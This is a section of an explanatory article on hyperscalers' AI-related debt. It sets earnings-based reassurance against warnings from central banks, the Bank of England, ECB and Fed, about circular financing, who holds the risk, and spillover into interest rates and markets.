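### The reassuring case and the central banks' warnings

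The best argument for staying calm is the growth in hyperscalers' earnings. According to Brill, their debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024 and their yearly EBITDA has grown by $323 billion. Brill expects EBITDA to keep growing by 30% a year from 2026 through 2029. The companies therefore added about $1.13 of debt for each extra dollar of yearly EBITDA, compared with the average of $1.80 that investment-grade companies outside finance owed per dollar of yearly EBITDA.

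These figures don't fit well with Morgan Stanley's estimate, reported by GMT8 Press, that hyperscalers' leverage had doubled from 0.9 times to 1.8. Adding debt at 1.13 times earnings can't raise an average that far. The two sources may define debt differently. For example, only one may count leases.

Contracted rent also protects some investors, which Tirupattur said was partly why spreads on securitized data center debt widened only modestly over the summer. Ally Betancourt, head of US credit strategy at J.P. Morgan Private Bank, thought fears about falling credit quality might be overblown, since much of the borrowing was by companies with rising earnings and little debt.

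Central banks accept much of this but worry about how the borrowers and lenders depend on each other. The Bank of England wrote in November that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that this made trouble in one area more likely to spread to others. Hyperscalers' total exposure of about $4 trillion could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that circular financing makes it hard to judge the underlying demand.

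A long lease protects bondholders if a tenant wants to leave, but they can still lose money if the tenant can't pay its rent. That risk is greater when an AI company can pay only because a chipmaker keeps investing in it, since a fall in chip sales could hurt the tenant, the chipmaker and the landlord's bondholders together.

The Fed's concern grew during the year. Ma (2026) reported in *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* that the Fed's staff economists weren't very worried about technology companies' borrowing in February. In the Fed's fall survey of market contacts, 87% named AI as a serious risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring, according to Lichtenberg. The survey covered only 23 contacts, who named possible shocks without saying how likely each was. Some were thinking of share prices or cyberattacks as well as debt.

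According to Lichtenberg, the Fed found that life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders held the riskier parts of data center debt. Life insurers are also important buyers of hyperscalers' 30-year bonds, so some may be exposed to AI through both. Fed governor Barr warned that uncertainty about who will bear losses can make selloffs worse, because investors may sell everything that looks similar. The Fed still considered the banking system sound and resilient, according to EconoTimes.

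AI borrowing may also make loans more expensive for borrowers who have nothing to do with AI. According to an estimate reported by Morningstar, hyperscalers, chipmakers and data center operators together would borrow more than the UK government in 2026. The Bank of England said the demand for capital might be pushing up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates around the world. A company outside technology could therefore pay more for a loan even if its credit spread hadn't changed. It is hard to tell how large this effect is, because oil prices and government deficits were also pushing rates up.

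In the week before the Bank published its report, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, lost more than $4 trillion in value before prices partly recovered. Some hedge funds sold investments to reduce their debts, which made the fall worse, but other markets were not much affected. On November 30, Brill still put investment-grade spreads in the high 70s. The Bank warned that a more severe shock could force investors to sell government bonds and other assets to cover their losses on shares.
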